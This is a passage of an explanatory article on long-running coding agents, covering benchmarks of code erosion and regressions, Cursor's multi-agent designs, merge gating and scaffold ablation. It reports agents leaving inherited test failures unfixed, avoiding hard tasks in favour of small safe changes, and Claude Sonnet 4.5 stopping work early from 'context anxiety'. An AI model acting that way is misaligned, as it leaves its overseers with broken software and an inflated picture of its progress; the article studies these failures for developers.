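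None of the 15 models solved any problem from start to finish. The best model, GPT-5.5, wrote code that passed every test, including those from earlier stages, in 14.8% of the 196 stages. Its code passed all the current stage's tests in 28.1% of stages, and all the tests of the core features in 66.8%. The 14.8% figure is low partly because a mistake that is made in the second stage and never fixed also causes every later stage to fail.

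Across the models, the core success rate fell from 64.6% in the first stage to 35.5% in the last, while the cost per stage more than doubled. Later stages may be harder, so the fall doesn't prove that the agents' own code hindered them. But *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, discussed below, compared agents working on developers' code with agents working on their own code, and found that tests on developers' code overstate the performance agents can sustain.

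Orlanski and colleagues also measured the quality of the code. They first gave each function a "mass":

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Complexity here is the number of independent paths through a function, which grows with every `if` and loop. *Erosion* is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has ten small functions, each with a complexity of 4 and 16 lines, and one large function with a complexity of 20 and 64 lines. Each small function has a mass of 16 and the large one has a mass of 160, so erosion is 160 ÷ 320, or 50%. If an agent keeps adding special cases to the large function until it has a complexity of 40 and 144 lines, its mass reaches 480 and erosion reaches 75%.

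Something similar happened in one run by Claude Opus 4.7, where the main function grew from 38 lines to 240. It had seven options, and the agent wrote the same pair of branches for each instead of one shared helper. The second measure, *verbosity*, is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. The table compares the agents' programs with 473 human-maintained Python projects:

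| | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | 68% | 34% |
| Verbosity | 44% | 19% |
| Erosion rose over time in | 77% of runs | 53% of projects |
| Typical rise in erosion per step | 2.6 points | 0.5 points |

The last row is only a rough comparison, because a step is a whole new stage in the agents' work but a sampled commit in the human projects.

Telling the agents to avoid bloated code cut GPT-5.5's erosion from 49% to 21%, but its strict success rate fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. With most models and prompts, the code started out tidier but deteriorated at about the same rate as without those instructions.

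*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) separates two ways one change can make the next harder: it can leave tests failing, or it can leave code that works but is hard to extend. The failing tests accounted for most of the later difficulty. Agents almost never fixed these failures, which accumulated from change to change. When an agent's code passed the earlier tests, the study detected no added difficulty, and none of the code properties it examined predicted trouble with the next task.

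So a developer should worry more about broken features than ugly code. Erosion may still matter over longer periods than these experiments cover, or when a person has to take over the code.

### How often agents break what worked

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measures regressions in existing projects. Each of its 100 tasks starts from an old version of a Python project and aims for a version that is, on average, 233 days and 71 commits later. An architect agent studies the tests that still fail and writes at most five requirements, which a programmer agent implements. The harness then reruns the tests, and the cycle repeats for up to 20 rounds.

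Most of the 20 models avoided regressions entirely in fewer than a quarter of the tasks. Only two, both Claude Opus models, did so in more than half. The models date from early 2026 or before, and newer models from the same company always scored higher overall.

A low rate like this doesn't require very careless agents. If every task ran for 20 rounds and each round had the same chance *r* of breaking something, the share of tasks with no regression would be

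(1 − *r*)²⁰

That share is only 25% when *r* is about 7%, and 50% when *r* is about 3.4%. An agent can therefore look reliable to someone who reviews a few of its changes and still break something on most long projects.

Regressions became more frequent in later rounds for 12 of the 20 models and smaller for 11, so neither pattern is very consistent. Chen and colleagues suggest that the easy work is done by then and the agents resort to trial and error. Code from 15 models beat the human version on a linter's style score, but code from all 20 scored worse than the human version on a maintainability index that accounts for complexity.

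### Hundreds of agents on one browser

When more agents work on a project, they have more chances to break each other's work, and the work must also be divided among them. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, ran hundreds of agents on a single project, sometimes for weeks. According to ZenML's *Scaling Multi-Agent Autonomous Coding Systems* (2026), the agents wrote a web browser of over a million lines in a week. In another project, they moved a codebase to React in three weeks, adding 266,000 lines and deleting 193,000.

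In Cursor's first design, all the agents had equal status and coordinated through a shared file, where each agent locked a task before starting it. The Decoder reports that agents kept their locks too long or failed to release them, so twenty agents got about as much done as two or three.

A simple example shows why locks can have such a large effect. Suppose a task takes ten minutes, and for four of those minutes the agent holds a lock that all the others need. One agent working alone finishes six tasks an hour. But only fifteen four-minute turns with the lock fit into an hour, so twenty agents finish at most fifteen tasks in that time, the equivalent of two and a half agents working without waiting.

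Cursor then let agents read the shared state freely and rejected a write only if another agent had changed the state in the meantime. According to the summary *Scale Agents with Planners and Workers for Week-Long Coding*, this was less fragile, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for a whole feature. Carlini's compiler agents, which also had no manager, likewise tended to pick the most obvious task.

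The design that worked better separates roles. Willison's summary, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026), describes planners and sub-planners that create tasks, workers that carry them out, and a judge that decides at the end of each cycle whether the project is complete. This probably helps because workers no longer choose their own tasks and so can't avoid the hard ones. Plushcap's *Towards self-driving codebases*, a summary of Cursor's follow-up post, describes a later version with thousands of agents, in which one root planner delegates to planners below it. Dividing the roles improved coordination but exposed new problems with synchronisation and resources.

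Cursor hasn't published a controlled comparison of these designs, and it sells the kind of agent it was testing. The models also improved, and Fortune (2026) reports Cursor's view that newer ones stay coherent for much longer, so the roles may not fully explain the results. As with OpenAI's million lines, the line counts don't show whether the code was good.

### Block every breaking change, or fix it afterwards?

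Developers disagree about what should happen when an agent's change fails a test. Carlini made his checks stricter so that new changes couldn't break old code. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI has few checks that can block a merge. When a test fails intermittently, the team often reruns it later instead of holding up the change. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce far more code than people can review, waiting wastes more time than correcting mistakes afterwards.

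The team relies on regular clean-up instead. At first, the engineers spent every Friday removing poor code, but they couldn't keep up with the agents. They then wrote down a set of principles, such as using shared utilities instead of writing new helper functions. Background agents now regularly look for code that violates these principles and propose small repairs. Lopopolo says that a person can review most of these repairs in under a minute, and that it is better to fix untidy code a little at a time than to let the problems build up.

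Which approach takes less time depends on how soon somebody repairs a fault. Suppose the full test suite takes 20 minutes, 5% of changes break something, and a fresh fault takes an hour to repair. Waiting for the tests adds 20 minutes to each change, while OpenAI's approach of merging at once adds an average of only three minutes, which is 5% of an hour. But if nobody notices the fault for ten sessions and each loses an hour to it, a breaking change takes up eleven hours, or an average of 33 minutes per change, and waiting for the tests saves time.

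The evidence suggests that unattended agents are usually in the second situation. In the study of later maintenance, they almost never repaired inherited test failures. They also have trouble fixing faults that someone points out. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 12 models develop software while the requirements changed and feedback reported what was missing or wrong. The best model completed 72.1% of the 61 tasks, but across all the models, only 15.4% of failed stages recovered within two corrective revisions.

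OpenAI's team had advantages that an unattended project lacks. Its engineers worked on the product throughout, hundreds of colleagues used it and could report faults, and a broken feature did limited harm because the product was an internal test version. The team's linters also strictly enforced the structure of the code, so the team was less permissive than its philosophy suggests. Lopopolo himself says that minimal gates would be irresponsible in a project with few changes.

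A strict gate is therefore the better default for an overnight run, and for any code that handles money or customer data. But it needs reliable tests. If a suite contains 300 tests that each fail at random 1% of the time, the gate will block about 95% of correct changes. Rerunning each failed test once reduces that to about 3%, but it can hide a real fault that appears only occasionally. The gate also needs an exception for tests that contradict the specification.

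When the full test suite is too slow to run on every change, a developer can require each change to pass a small set of fast, reliable tests before it merges, and run the remaining tests after, say, every 16 merges. If any of these fail, the halving method from the compiler project can find a single bad change among the 16 in four more runs, and the harness can undo it before many other agents have built on it.

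Recurring clean-up deals with code that passes the tests but has become repetitive or tangled, so it doesn't replace a gate. Lopopolo gives no measurements of how much it helps, and the results on maintenance effort suggest that the benefit to the next task may be small. Clean-up can also break working features, so it should go through the same tests as any other change.

### Why these designs age

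Some parts of a scaffold exist only because of a weakness in a particular model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to wrap up its work too early when it seemed to be approaching the limit of its context window, a behavior Anthropic calls "context anxiety". Compaction didn't fix this, because the same agent continued with a shortened history. The engineers instead used *context resets*, which end the session and start a new agent with an empty window and a handoff file. Resets solved the problem but made runs slower, more complicated and more expensive.

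When the engineers used the same scaffold with Claude Opus 4.5, the behaviour had disappeared. The resets had become "dead weight", according to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*. Rajasekaran removed them and ran the agents in one continuous session with compaction. With the next model, he could also stop dividing the work into single features:

| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
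| Context resets | yes | no | no |
| One feature at a time | yes | yes | no |
| Separate evaluator | no | after each feature | after each long round of building |
| Shared files on disk | yes | yes | yes |

In Anthropic's earlier post, Opus 4.5 failed to build a copy of claude.ai, even with compaction. The two accounts are compatible if the model could do without resets but still needed a plan, small steps and someone to check its work. However, Prabaker said in his talk that Opus 4.5 was the model with context anxiety, and that the anxiety went away with Opus 4.6. Since engineers at the same company remember this differently, other developers should test their own set-up instead of relying on a model's name.

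Rajasekaran says that every component of a scaffold contains an assumption about what the model can't do alone. By that reasoning, components that supply missing information should stay useful longer than those that compensate for weak concentration or planning. A better model may not need its work split into small pieces, but it still can't know the shop's approval rule unless someone has recorded it.

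It also helps to make compaction reversible, because it is hard to predict which of the discarded details a later step will need. Anthropic's hosted service for long-running agents therefore keeps a complete log of each session outside the context window. The scaffold can retrieve any part of the log, so developers can change how they summarise it for a new model without losing the history.

### Finding out whether a component still helps

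Rajasekaran first tried to simplify his scaffold by removing many parts at once. The results got worse, and he couldn't tell which of the removed parts had mattered. He then removed one part at a time and checked how the results changed.

A developer can make this more reliable by repeating the runs and measuring the results with held-out tests. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), for example, agents receive 20 requests in sequence, each in a fresh conversation, and build on their own code. After each request, the harness runs the hidden tests for that request and all earlier ones, which shows whether the new feature works and whether an old one has broken.

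The requests have to depend on each other, or a missing progress file will make little difference. *FeatureArc* (2026), another benchmark of this kind, first split single feature requests into stages. The stages turned out to be nearly independent, so it took successive versions of the same feature from real projects instead.

Detecting a small difference takes many runs. If the agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs with a component and 6 of 10 without it, the difference is 20 points, with a margin of error of about 39 points. With 100 runs each, the margin is about 12 points. Few developers can afford that many long runs, so it helps to count how many requirements each run satisfies instead of only whether it succeeded, and to use the same tasks with and without the component. If the results look about the same, the developer can drop a component that adds a lot of time or expense.

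Components that guard against rare accidents need a different test, because the accident may not happen in any of the runs. The developer can cause the accident on purpose. To test the routine at the start of a session, the developer can break the login page, begin a new session and see whether the agent notices before it starts on the next feature. To test the feature list, the developer can mark a broken feature as passing and see whether any later agent corrects it.

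Removing one component at a time can still mislead the developer when two components do the same job. The progress file and the git history both record what earlier agents did, so an agent may work well with only one of them but fail with neither. Before deleting two components that each seemed unnecessary, the developer should test the scaffold without both.
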